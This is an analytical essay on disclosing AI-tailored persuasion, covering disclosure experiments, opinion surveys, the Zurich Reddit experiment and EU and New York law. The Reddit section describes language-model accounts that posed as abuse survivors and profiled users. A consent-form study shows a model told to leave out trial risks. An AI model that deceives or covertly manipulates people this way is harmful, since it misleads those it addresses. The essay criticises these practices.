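This does not mean that hiding the persuasion made it ten times weaker, because the hidden version had to wait for the user to raise the subject, which may seldom have happened. The open version was entirely about the policy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare equally long conversations on the same subject. The result does show that a chatbot has fewer chances to persuade when it must hide that it is trying to. Velez and colleagues think that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because people outside an experiment can refuse an openly persuasive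 conversation.

The flu agency faces a slightly different choice. It needs to keep quiet only about how it chose the argument, so it can still write to the parent as often as it likes and openly ask her to get vaccinated.

### How much of the effect survives

A common measure helps in comparing these results. Let $E_0$ be the outcome without the influence, $E_u$ the outcome when the influence is undisclosed, and $E_d$ the outcome when it is disclosed. The share of the effect that survives disclosure is

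$$S = \frac{E_d - E_0}{E_u - E_0}$$

For the chatbot with instructions to persuade, this is $6.3/12.6$, or about half. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the comparison is with people whose assistant listed the sponsored book first but did not promote it:

$$S = \frac{55.5 - 26.8}{61.2 - 26.8} = \frac{28.7}{34.4} \approx 0.83$$

The margins of error are wide. The share of the effect that survives disclosure could be roughly 27 to 65 percent for the chatbot and 64 to 100 percent for the book assistant. These ranges barely overlap, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference, but that is not enough to conclude that commercial persuasion survives disclosure better than political persuasion does.

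One reason is that the experiments disclosed different things. The book shoppers saw a warning and a label but not the assistant's instructions, and most of them reported no bias. A disclosure that people overlook will reduce the effect less, whatever the subject.

The two figures also measure different outcomes, since one is the share of people who chose a sponsored book and the other is an average movement on a scale. A shopper who trusts the assistant a little less may still pick the same book, particularly if the alternatives are no better, but someone answering on a 0-to-100 scale can register a small doubt by moving the slider a few points less.

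The chatbot experiment also lacked a group that had no persuasive conversation, so its calculation assumes that opinions would otherwise have stayed the same. If people would have moved two points towards the policy just by thinking about it and answering the questions again, the surviving share would be $4.3/10.6$, or about 41 percent. The book experiment had a comparison group, so it does not need this assumption.

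### Whether a weaker effect means a failed test

Kant's publicity test seems to count against any plan that stops working once people know about it. A plan that loses only half its effect is harder to classify, and people can have a good reason for being less persuaded.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, eight of the ten relevant facts support it, and if it is bad, only four do. A neutral adviser picks one fact at random, and it supports the policy. The probability that the policy is good rises from 50 percent to

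$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 67\%$$

An advocate would have found a supporting fact whether the policy was good or bad, so hearing the same fact from an advocate should leave the probability at 50 percent. A listener who mistakes the advocate for a neutral adviser becomes 17 percentage points too confident, even though the fact is true. Disclosure corrects this mistake, and the advocate can still inform the listener. Producing five supporting facts would show that the policy is good, because a bad policy has only four.

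People reason well when they discount advice from someone with a stake in their choice, so if a message loses some influence after disclosure, that does not by itself show that the sender did anything wrong. Most people would listen differently to a salesman after learning that he works on commission, but that does not make selling on commission indefensible.

Luban's version of Kant's test depends on whether people have morally good grounds for the reaction that defeats a plan. Here they do, but the grounds count against only part of the plan. A campaign could announce "we will give people the best evidence for our policy" and keep whatever influence the evidence deserves. If it added "and let them think our chatbot is neutral", it would lose the extra influence that comes from that mistake. The order not to reveal the chatbot's goal belongs to this second part of the plan. On this reading,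 the loss of half the effect is a reason to object to the concealment but not to the arguments.

The experiments don't show whether people discounted the messages by the right amount. Some may have dismissed good evidence because a card made them suspicious. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly lower trust in AI generally, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not test whether it weakened persuasion towards well-supported conclusions. For a health agency, the main risk of disclosure is that people will dismiss good evidence. A parent who learns that a system inferred her anxiety might disregard a true statement about protecting her child.

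An effect also does not pass the publicity test just because it survives disclosure. It may survive because people overlooked the disclosure, as many book shoppers apparently did, or because the notice was itself persuasive. A company's sales could stay the same after disclosure even if it had no good public defence of its method.

What the surviving share does affect is the sender's willingness to disclose. In the earlier invented example, 40 percent of people get vaccinated without a message, 42 percent with a generic one and 43 percent with a tailored one. If the agency has to disclose the tailoring, and a share $S$ of the tailored message's whole effect survives, the vaccination rate becomes

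$$40 + 3S$$

If half the effect remains after disclosure, this is 41.5 percent, which is worse than sending the generic message. If 83 percent remains, it is 42.5 percent, which is better. The agency should give up tailoring if less than two thirds of the effect would remain, assuming that the generic message needs no such disclosure. An agency that gains from tailoring only while recipients don't know about it would struggle to defend the practice to them.

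### Disclosing both the aim and the personal data

No participant in these experiments was told both what a tailored message was meant to achieve and which of their data had shaped it. The chatbot that disclosed its instructions did not use a profile. The warnings on political advertisements mentioned tailoring, but did not say what the advertiser wanted or which trait the text was meant to match.

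The closest experiment is by Wei and colleagues, whose chatbot used people's heart rate and pupil size. After participants learned about the sensors, the data did not clearly become less useful for changing their opinions, but the study was small and could have missed such a change. Participants learned only that the chatbot could use the data, not how the data altered a particular reply.

A fuller disclosure to the parent might read, "We want you to book a flu vaccination. A computer system chose this argument because your questions on our website suggested that you worry about your child." This would tell her most of what Bovens thought a watchful person should be able to discover. It might embarrass her or seem considerate, and nobody can predict from the existing experiments which reaction would be more common.

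To find out how disclosure affects tailoring, researchers would need at least four groups: people who get a tailored or a generic message, each with or without a disclosure. They could then check whether the advantage of the tailored message shrinks when both kinds of message come with an equally detailed disclosure. This requires many participants. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of $\delta$ points, each group needs about

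$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the spread of opinions after allowing for what people thought beforehand. In the chatbot experiment, $\sigma$ was about 19.4 points. If tailoring adds one point of persuasion and disclosure removes half of it, each group needs about 47,000 people, or nearly 190,000 in total. That is more than twice as many as took part in Hackenburg's study of 19 language models. If tailoring adds five points, about 7,500 people are enough. Researchers would therefore do better to start with a kind of tailoring that already has a clear effect, such as the references to people's own lives that made investment advice more persuasive.

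## Surveys and exposed cases: could senders defend the practice in public?

People might object to the health agency's practice even if it told everyone about its profiles and lost none of its influence. Researchers have asked thousands of people about similar practices, but their answers are only indirect evidence on the publicity principle, because surveys measure whether people approve of a practice and the principle requires that the sender could defend it in public.

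### Justification and approval

Public approval doesn't always coincide with a sender's ability to defend a practice to the people it affects. A council that closes an unsafe swimming pool may face furious residents and still be able to show them the inspection report and explain why it had no better option. Conversely, a large majority might approve of flu messages that distress a few bereaved people, since most of those who approve will never get one. The agency would then have a popular policy that it couldn't justify to the bereaved.

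How much a poll counts also depends on the version of the test. Under Kant's test, actual opinions matter only if they point to reasons that an ideally rational public would share. Under Thaler and Sunstein's, a government has to defend a practice to its own citizens. If most of them still reject it after hearing the best case for it, officials who call it publicly defensible are probably wrong. But survey respondents usually read only a sentence or two about a practice and no case for it, so their answers are better evidence of what a sender would have to justify than of whether the sender could justify it.

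### Which data and purposes people accept

Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*, surveyed 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States in autumn 2019. They asked how acceptable it was for "social media and other websites" to use people's data and past online activities to personalise various services. They asked separately about the personal information and the records that companies might use. The four possible answers ranged from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable".

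| Purpose or data | Answer | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping recommendations | Acceptable | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Search results | Acceptable | 63% | 60% | 71% |
| Political advertising | Unacceptable | 61% | 61% | 51% |
| Using a person's political views | Unacceptable | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| Using browsing and search history | Unacceptable | 63% | 58% | 53% |

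The margin of error is about three percentage points, so Americans were roughly evenly split on political advertising and political views. People on the left and right gave similar answers in all three countries.

Most respondents also objected to using personal tragedies, which the system did when it wrote to the widow. The anxious parent's case is less clear. Most people objected to using search history, which resembles the questions she typed into the agency's website, but 68 percent of Americans accepted the use of personality traits.

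Shopping was among the purposes that respondents accepted most widely, although the air-purifier company seemed harder to defend in public than the health agency. Respondents were probably thinking of ordinary product suggestions, not of a company that looks for worried parents. People who approve of a broad purpose don't necessarily approve of everything a sender might do for it.

Between 64 and 75 percent of respondents, depending on the country, found personalised services more acceptable on average than either the information or the data that those services use. Kozyreva and colleagues call this an "acceptability gap". People may value both privacy and convenience and not have settled the conflict between them. Or they may not realise how much the services depend on their data, in which case their approval does little to help a sender defend the whole practice. An agency would probably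 get more approval if it polled people about "reminders that suit you" than if it asked about reading what they type, much as Kant's test is easier to pass with a vague maxim.

These answers predate AI-written campaigns, and the questions were about websites, not public health agencies. The sample also excluded people over 65, including many whom a flu campaign would most want to reach. Acceptance generally fell with age, so people over 65 might be even less accepting.

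A new survey about the flu campaign could borrow from more recent questionnaires. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people separately rate whether a way of personalising AI, such as using their demographics or psychological characteristics, would be useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses two statements about chatbots that personalise conversations with data such as people's online activity. The statements are identical except that one adds "with the permission of the user". Comparing the answers to such a pair would indicate how much people object to the use of the data itself and how much they object to the lack of permission.

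### Reactions to AI in political campaigns

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, report an experiment they ran in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the other side of the issue had contacted them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaigner or chatbot either shared information and left people to decide what to do with it, or used "persuasion techniques" to change their minds and adapted its arguments to what they said.

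Participants rated the acceptability of this outreach on a seven-point scale. The averages below are a rough calculation from the published results.

| Imagined outreach | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| A human shares information | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| An AI chatbot shares information | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A human persuades and adapts | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| An AI chatbot persuades and adapts | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Only the human who shares information scored above 4, the middle of the scale. People found a chatbot that merely answers questions roughly as acceptable as a human trying to change their minds.

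Respondents seem to have disliked AI and persuasion for different reasons. Persuasion increased people's sense that their freedom was threatened by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, while AI increased it by 0.19 and 0.27. But AI did more than persuasion to convince people that this "is not how campaigns should operate". It also worsened their opinion of the organisation responsible by about half a point in each country. AI made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part, so a campaign that counted only conversations would miss the damage to its reputation.

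The experiment cannot show what people think of tailoring alone, because every description of persuasive outreach mentioned both persuasion techniques and adapted arguments. The lower ratings might be a reaction to either. The imagined campaigner adapts to what people say during the conversation, which they may find less objectionable than tailoring based on a profile compiled beforehand.

Such outreach could still pass the publicity principle despite ratings below the midpoint. People also rated persuasion by a human below the midpoint, yet a campaign can usually defend sending canvassers to argue for its position. Participants were also imagining an opponent on an issue they cared about deeply. People without a strong view may be more tolerant, as the experiment on disclosing a chatbot's instructions suggested.

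### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

People's reactions to a real case are harder to sort into categories, but they show what people object to after they have been influenced. Users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates using accounts that posted text written by language models.

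The accounts posted about 1,700 comments, some with invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system assigned each discussion at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the user's post. For personalised replies, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had won a delta. In every case, the system generated 16 candidate replies, a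 model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies received a delta 18.0 percent of the time, generic ones 16.8 percent and the third kind 9.0 percent. The margins of error for the first two overlap almost completely, so the experiment provides little evidence that the profiles helped. Comments by people received a delta only 2.7 percent of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the models' writing from the effects of choosing the best of 16 drafts and of any invented life stories.

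The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent", and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the Reddit study as one of four parts of a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debates about values. According to the university, the committee thought the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) add that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting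 it again. The researchers replied that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and had accepted that prior consent was impractical.

The researchers had always planned to tell the forum afterwards, and they wrote to its moderators in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and informed users on 26 April. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), one moderator recalls that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative reaction. Users called the experiment "violating" and "shameful", and Reddit's chief legal officer threatened legal action. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first argued that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and one of them wrote that the team was receiving dozens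 of death threats.

### Which tests the experiment failed

| What the researchers did | Test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posted AI text without saying so | Type transparency | The forum banned undisclosed AI, so users had no reason to expect it |
| Invented life stories | Publicity principle | The stories carry weight only with readers who believe them |
| Inferred traits from users' histories | In-principle token transparency | A watchful user could not tell which replies drew on a profile |
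| Experimented on people without asking | Hansen and Jespersen's rule of individual consent | The researchers used hidden means to influence deliberate opinions |
| Changed the method without a new review, according to the moderators | Schmidt's condition of outside control | Nobody outside the team could object in time |

We can condemn the invented life stories without a theory of nudging. A survivor's account is evidence about what abuse is like, so an invented one misleads even readers who weigh it carefully. A sender who told no lies and claimed no false identity would avoid this failure but might still fail the other tests.

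The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence that the AI went undetected than it seems, because some users may have had suspicions and kept quiet. The moderators had to assure them that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reported that 21 of these were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. Something about those accounts evidently looked wrong, though not necessarily the writing.

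Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, but readers still cannot tell which ones were tailored to a particular user, because the archive does not record which comments used a profile. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify all 1,532 released comments. The account claimed an identity or personal experience in 42.9 percent of them, and 46.1 percent referred to the identity of the other person or their group. The second figure is not the share of tailored comments, since it includes remarks such as a mention of teenagers in a debate about teenagers.

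### What people objected to

Users and moderators learned about the tailoring, the false identities and the lack of consent at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their anger. The moderators complained about all three. They wrote that the AI had targeted users "in personal ways that they did not sign up for", and most of the examples they listed were false identities. The Decoder reported that the moderators were especially critical of the personalisation and the lack of consent. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias instead stress that the researchers used bots to "secretly impersonate people".

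OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and the moderators described that design as more ethical. They seem to have objected less to researchers using people's posts than to the Zurich team using them to influence people. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator said that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first. This team had not asked, and the moderator said it was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

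The experiment would probably have caused an outcry even without profiling. The forum's ban on undisclosed AI covered the generic replies too, and the moderators said they would have refused permission for the study. Tailoring seems to have made the offence more personal. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a sender such as the flu agency, which uses its own name and tells the truth but does not mention its profiles.

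### The researchers' defence

The researchers defended themselves in public. They pointed out that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views, and added that the subject was important and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. They also argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who know about an experiment do not behave as they would towards a malicious actor.

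The last argument resembles the case for unannounced police raids. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made a similar point, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok on war plans, which a society can agree to keep secret without knowing their contents. The researchers could likewise have asked the forum to permit a hidden study sometime in the following year. The moderators would have refused with good reason, because people came to the forum to talk with other people. On Luban's version of Kant's test, a plan is unjust if it depends on denying people the chance to refuse on good grounds.

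To test an unaware audience, the researchers had to hide that an AI was writing, but they did not have to let it pose as a rape survivor. They could answer that malicious actors would invent such people too, but that fits badly with their description of the study as a test of persuasion "in an ethical scenario".

The claim that somebody checked every comment is worrying because it means the Zurich researchers read the invented stories and posted them anyway, whereas auditors might just overlook the widow's message. A sender's own review offers little protection if the reviewers share the sender's view of what counts as harm. The bioethicist Samia Hurst also rejected low risk as a sufficient excuse, telling Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must be informed about risks "even if those risks are low".

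### Recruiting patients for a clinical trial

A 2026 case study by Rudra, Balke and colleagues examined a similar risk without experimenting on anyone. According to TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026), they had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a cancer trial that was the first to test its treatment in humans. One text followed standard instructions, one had to be strictly neutral, and one had to nudge patients subtly towards enrolling.

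The nudged text emphasised close monitoring, the reversibility of the decision or treatment, and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two texts disclosed, including bleeding and heart rhythm disturbance. Omitting a serious risk is worse than a change in emphasis that alters no facts, which is how TU Braunschweig presents it. A patient who bled after enrolling could justly complain that they had no fair chance to decide. The study shows that a model can write this way when told to. Because it used only one text for each instruction and no patients read them, it doesn't show how often a model would do so or how many people would enrol as a result. The texts were also not tailored to individuals.

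The researchers propose five safeguards:

- Neutral communication should be the default.
- Hospitals and sponsors should have formal rules for prompts, including a ban on wording designed to recruit.
- Independent reviewers should examine how developers tune the model.
- Ethics committees should document the prompts, the outputs and the safeguards, so that others can audit them.
- The people running a trial should set out in advance which kinds of influence they permit.

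In Zurich, a committee that had to document the prompts would have found the false statement about consent. If the team had needed to list permitted influences, it would have had to say whether the accounts could invent life stories. But the committee could only give advice, and better documents would not have let it stop the study.

A neutral default suits a consent form better than a flu campaign. Patients who read a consent form are deciding whether to accept risks partly for the benefit of others, and the form exists to protect that decision, whereas a health agency can legitimately recommend a vaccine. The agency could still adopt the other four safeguards, replacing the ban on recruitment with a ban on omitting relevant risks. Someone other than the officials who want more bookings could then at least see its prompts.

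### Cases that stay hidden

The Zurich experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it, as they had planned. Companies and campaigns that tailor messages in secret have no such plan, so the known cases are a poor guide to those that remain secret.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 senders secretly tailor their messages. Ten also lie about who they are, and half of those ten get caught. The other 90 use hidden profiles but tell no lies, and 2 percent of them get caught. The public would hear of about five liars and two others. About 70 percent of exposed senders would be liars, compared with 10 percent of all 100.

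People who judged tailoring by its scandals would therefore think it more dishonest than it is. They would also think it less common than it is, because they would know of only seven senders out of 100. But if the worst senders were also the best at hiding, people could think tailoring more honest than it is, and the exposed cases alone can't show which is true. Inspecting randomly chosen senders would give less biased evidence, if the inspectors could demand the instructions, the profiles and the messages.

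## Legal rules that require disclosure of persuasion

Inspectors can demand a sender's instructions, profiles and messages only if a law entitles them to. The European Union has two laws that apply directly to tailored persuasion, the AI Act and a regulation on political advertising. New York State has a narrower law on personalised prices. Lawmakers had to settle details that nudge ethics can leave open, such as who must tell whom, and by when.

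### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Using such a technique breaks the rule only if the practice also meets every other condition, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

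The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued non-binding guidelines on these bans in February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. According to EPR, a network of disability service providers, significant harm under the guidelines can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. Susser and his co-authors called Cambridge Analytica's practices manipulative regardless of whether they worked, but Article 5 allows hidden influence that harms nobody. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU media law forbids subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. That older rule has no harm condition, so it is closer to Bovens's view of subliminal images.

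Harm can also build up too slowly for anyone to trace it to a particular message. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the ban covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent such harm from long relationships with therapeutic chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. A regulator would then have to show that the conversations, rather than the illness that led the person to the chatbot, caused the harm.

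The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, left the Act's rule on manipulation unchanged. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They concern apps that produce fake nude images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

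### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list two exceptions, for cases where it is obvious that the other party is an AI and for some systems used against crime.

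The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. A public agency that builds its own chatbot is a provider. If the agency instead uses a company's chatbot under the company's name, the company has to build in the notice, even though the agency decides what the chatbot argues for.

The Commission says one purpose of these duties is to reduce "manipulation at scale". But Article 50(1) doesn't require a provider to reveal what a chatbot is meant to achieve or what information it has about the user. The notice accompanies a particular conversation, as token transparency would require, but it tells users only that they are talking to an AI, not how the AI may be influencing them. It helps most in cases like the Zurich experiment, where Reddit users had every reason to think they were arguing with people, and least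 with an ordinary chatbot, which nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised without a label.

Krook cites evidence that labels can increase people's trust in an AI system. That would fit Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

Two other parts of Article 50 are more relevant to tailored text. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). Such a mark could show that AI wrote the parent's flu message, but not why the message mentions her child.

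Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to tell the people they use it on. An operator of a chatbot like the one that secretly read people's heart rate and pupil size would probably have to disclose that it was doing so. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The flu agency inferred the parent's anxiety from the content of questions she typed, so it would probably not have to tell her. The inference is the same in both cases, and the parent could not detect it, just as participants could not detect the sensors.

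### Labels and data limits for political advertising

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) is much more demanding, though it covers only political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It counts as political advertising almost any message from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or a law.

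Every political advertisement that a paid service publishes must carry a label identifying it as political and naming the person or organisation that sponsored it. The label must also state whether the publisher or sponsor targeted the advertisement. A longer notice, in the advertisement or easy to find from it, gives details such as the amount spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years.

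Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertising online must also let recipients find out which groups they targeted, what kinds of personal data they used, why they chose those criteria, and whether they used AI to target or deliver the advertisement. They must publish a plain-language policy on their targeting and keep records of the criteria they used. These rules provide much of what Bovens wanted, because the policy provides type transparency and the information attached to each advertisement provides much of token transparency, if people read it.

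The regulation also limits what senders may do, even when they disclose it. They may use only data that they collected from the person, and only if the person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. The ban covers sensitive traits that a sender infers from ordinary data, even if the inference is wrong. The consent requirement resembles Hansen and Jespersen's demand for individual consent, except that people consent to the use of their data and not to a particular message.

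Regulators are still working out where acceptable tailoring ends. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, asked in a discussion paper for a March 2026 meeting how the industry distinguishes between "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling" (EDPB, 2026). Participants had no settled answer, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026). Several speakers said that political targeting increasingly relies on personality traits inferred from how people write or what they buy. A sender may sincerely regard "open to new experiences" as an ordinary trait, even though it partly predicts how people vote.

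### An archive for texts with one reader

The regulation also requires the Commission to set up a public archive of online political advertisements. Very large platforms must make their advertisements available there as soon as they are published, and other online publishers must do so within 72 hours. Each advertisement must stay in the archive for seven years after it was last shown, and anyone must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once.

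An archive like this would do much of what Titova proposes, since each group of voters could look up what a candidate had told the others. But the regulation seems to have been written for advertisements that many people see. It defines a political advertisement as an "instance" of political advertising, so a campaign that generates a million different texts has arguably produced a million advertisements, each needing its own label, notice and archive entry.

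This reading would help the recipient. A sender that uses personal data to target people must state how many individuals an advertisement reached, so if the parent read that her message had gone to one person, she would know it was written for her. The archive would be hard to browse, but software could sort it easily, and a journalist could compare the messages sent to parents with those sent to business owners. The archive could also expose recipients, because a tailored message can itself identify its reader, even though the regulation requires publishers to leave unrelated people's details out of the notices.

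A campaign might prefer to file one typical text for each group. That would protect recipients and keep the archive readable, but the campaign would choose the examples, which could easily omit a few objectionable messages. A better compromise would be to publish a random sample with personal details removed and let auditors search the rest. Participants at the EDPB's meeting raised the related question of whether senders must explain each targeting criterion separately or a campaign as a whole.

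The archive also depends on the European Commission, which has to build it. Publishers' duties to the archive begin only on the day it is deployed, according to the Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft.

### Private messages and chatbots

The rules on labels, notices and the archive apply only when someone provides a political advertising service, normally for payment. They do not apply to emails, text messages or phone calls that involve no such service. In an example from the Commission's draft, a candidate who writes and publishes posts on her own social media account does not have to make any disclosure.

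When a candidate's own staff use a language model to write to voters, the regulation treats this as an in-house activity, to which only the rules on targeting apply. The candidate needs each voter's consent to use their data for online political advertising and has to explain the targeting to them, but she does not have to enter the messages in the public archive. If she hires an agency to send the same texts, the rules on labels, notices and the archive apply as well, even though the influence on voters is the same.

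Under an exception to the consent rule, a party may send its members newsletters based on subscription data without asking them again. But the exception ends if the party uses personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive". It therefore covers a newsletter that is the same for every member, but not one that a model rewrites for each of them. This is one of the few places where the regulation clearly covers tailoring as well as targeting. Elsewhere, it defines targeting by whom a sender addresses, and its duty to disclose AI covers targeting and delivery but not writing.

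The regulation might well cover a chatbot that a party pays an agency to run. Nobody wrote it with chatbots in mind, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that it does not govern them, but its definition covers messages sent "by any means". The label would be easy to add. It is much less clear what the archive should contain, because the advertisement would be a conversation that the voter helped to write. It is also unclear whether a company that only rents a language model to a campaign provides a political advertising service. The Commission's draft exempts services with no direct influence on an advertisement's content, but a model that chooses the argument has a great deal of influence, even if the company does not know who is using it.

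### How platforms responded

Google and Meta announced, before the regulation applied in full, that they would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Participants at the EDPB's meeting said that many platforms and publishers had also cut back or stopped, because the definition of political advertising was unclear and systems for collecting consent were expensive. They said that very little online political advertising remained in some countries, even during elections. These are participants' views, not a count of advertisements, and many of the participants came from the industry.

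A transparency rule can therefore reduce hidden influence by making open influence too burdensome. Voters may see less tailored advertising, which some would welcome, but new candidates without a large following also lose a way to reach them. Campaigns can still use unpaid posts, private messages and volunteers with chatbots, which the rules on labels and the archive cover least. If campaigns move their spending there, the public could know less about political persuasion than before.

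### New York's notice on personalised prices

Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025, a seller that sets a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data must display this sentence with the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

The notice appears with each affected price, when the customer is deciding whether to pay it. It gives customers a fact they cannot learn by looking at the price, just as the parent cannot learn from her message that it was tailored. A legislature could adapt the sentence for persuasive text by replacing "price was set" with "message was written". This notice would cost little to provide and would not reveal anyone's profile.

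Such a notice would also reveal very little. The sentence New York requires omits which data the seller used and whether the customer is paying more or less than others. A customer who sees it can at least compare prices with a friend or another shop, but a reader who learns that an algorithm chose an argument has no equally simple comparison. A useful notice would therefore need to link to the standard version of the message.

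New York's law also applies only to prices, which are incentives and not nudges. It would require the air-purifier company to display the notice if it used the anxious parent's profile to charge her an extra ten dollars, but not if it used the profile to persuade her to buy a purifier she did not need.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | When | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
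| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody, because it is a ban | Nothing | Not applicable | Neither type nor token transparency |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system's provider | That this is an AI, to the person dealing with it | By the first interaction | Identity disclosure for each conversation, but no transparency about the influence |
| Regulation 2024/900, labels and notices | The publisher, using the sponsor's information | That this is a political advertisement, who sponsored it and whether it was targeted, to everyone who sees it | With the advertisement | Token transparency about the aim |
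| Regulation 2024/900, targeting rules | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | The kinds of data and the reasons for targeting, to recipients; a general policy, to the public | With the advertisement; the policy stays public | Type transparency and much of token transparency |
| Regulation 2024/900, archive | The publisher | The advertisements and their notices, to the public | Within 72 hours at most, once the archive exists | Comparison between messages |
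| New York's pricing law | The seller | That an algorithm used the customer's data, to that customer | With the price | Token transparency about the use of data |

### The flu message, the air purifier and the campaign

Suppose all three senders operate in the EU. The health agency has the fewest duties. Official public information is not political advertising unless it is designed to influence a vote or a law. A one-way text message does not fit Article 50(1) well either, since the examples in DLA Piper (2026), such as chatbots and voice assistants, all respond to the user. Data protection law limits how the agency can use health records, but neither the political advertising law nor the AI Act would clearly require it to tell the parent that her message was tailored.

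The ban on manipulation would not help her, since getting vaccinated is unlikely to harm her. It probably would not help the widow either, who received a message about passing flu to someone you love. Her distress might count as psychological harm, but the ban covers only harm that comes from distorting someone's decision. If she reads the message, is upset and does nothing, the message has not changed her decision.

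The air-purifier company is in much the same position under these laws. A parent who spends €200 on a useless purifier probably hasn't suffered significant harm, but 10,000 such parents lose €2 million between them. Article 5 mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add the losses together. It would still have to prove that the company's technique was manipulative and impaired the parents' ability to decide. Consumer law on misleading advertising would probably be easier to use against false or exaggerated claims, but a true message that plays on a worry would be harder to challenge.

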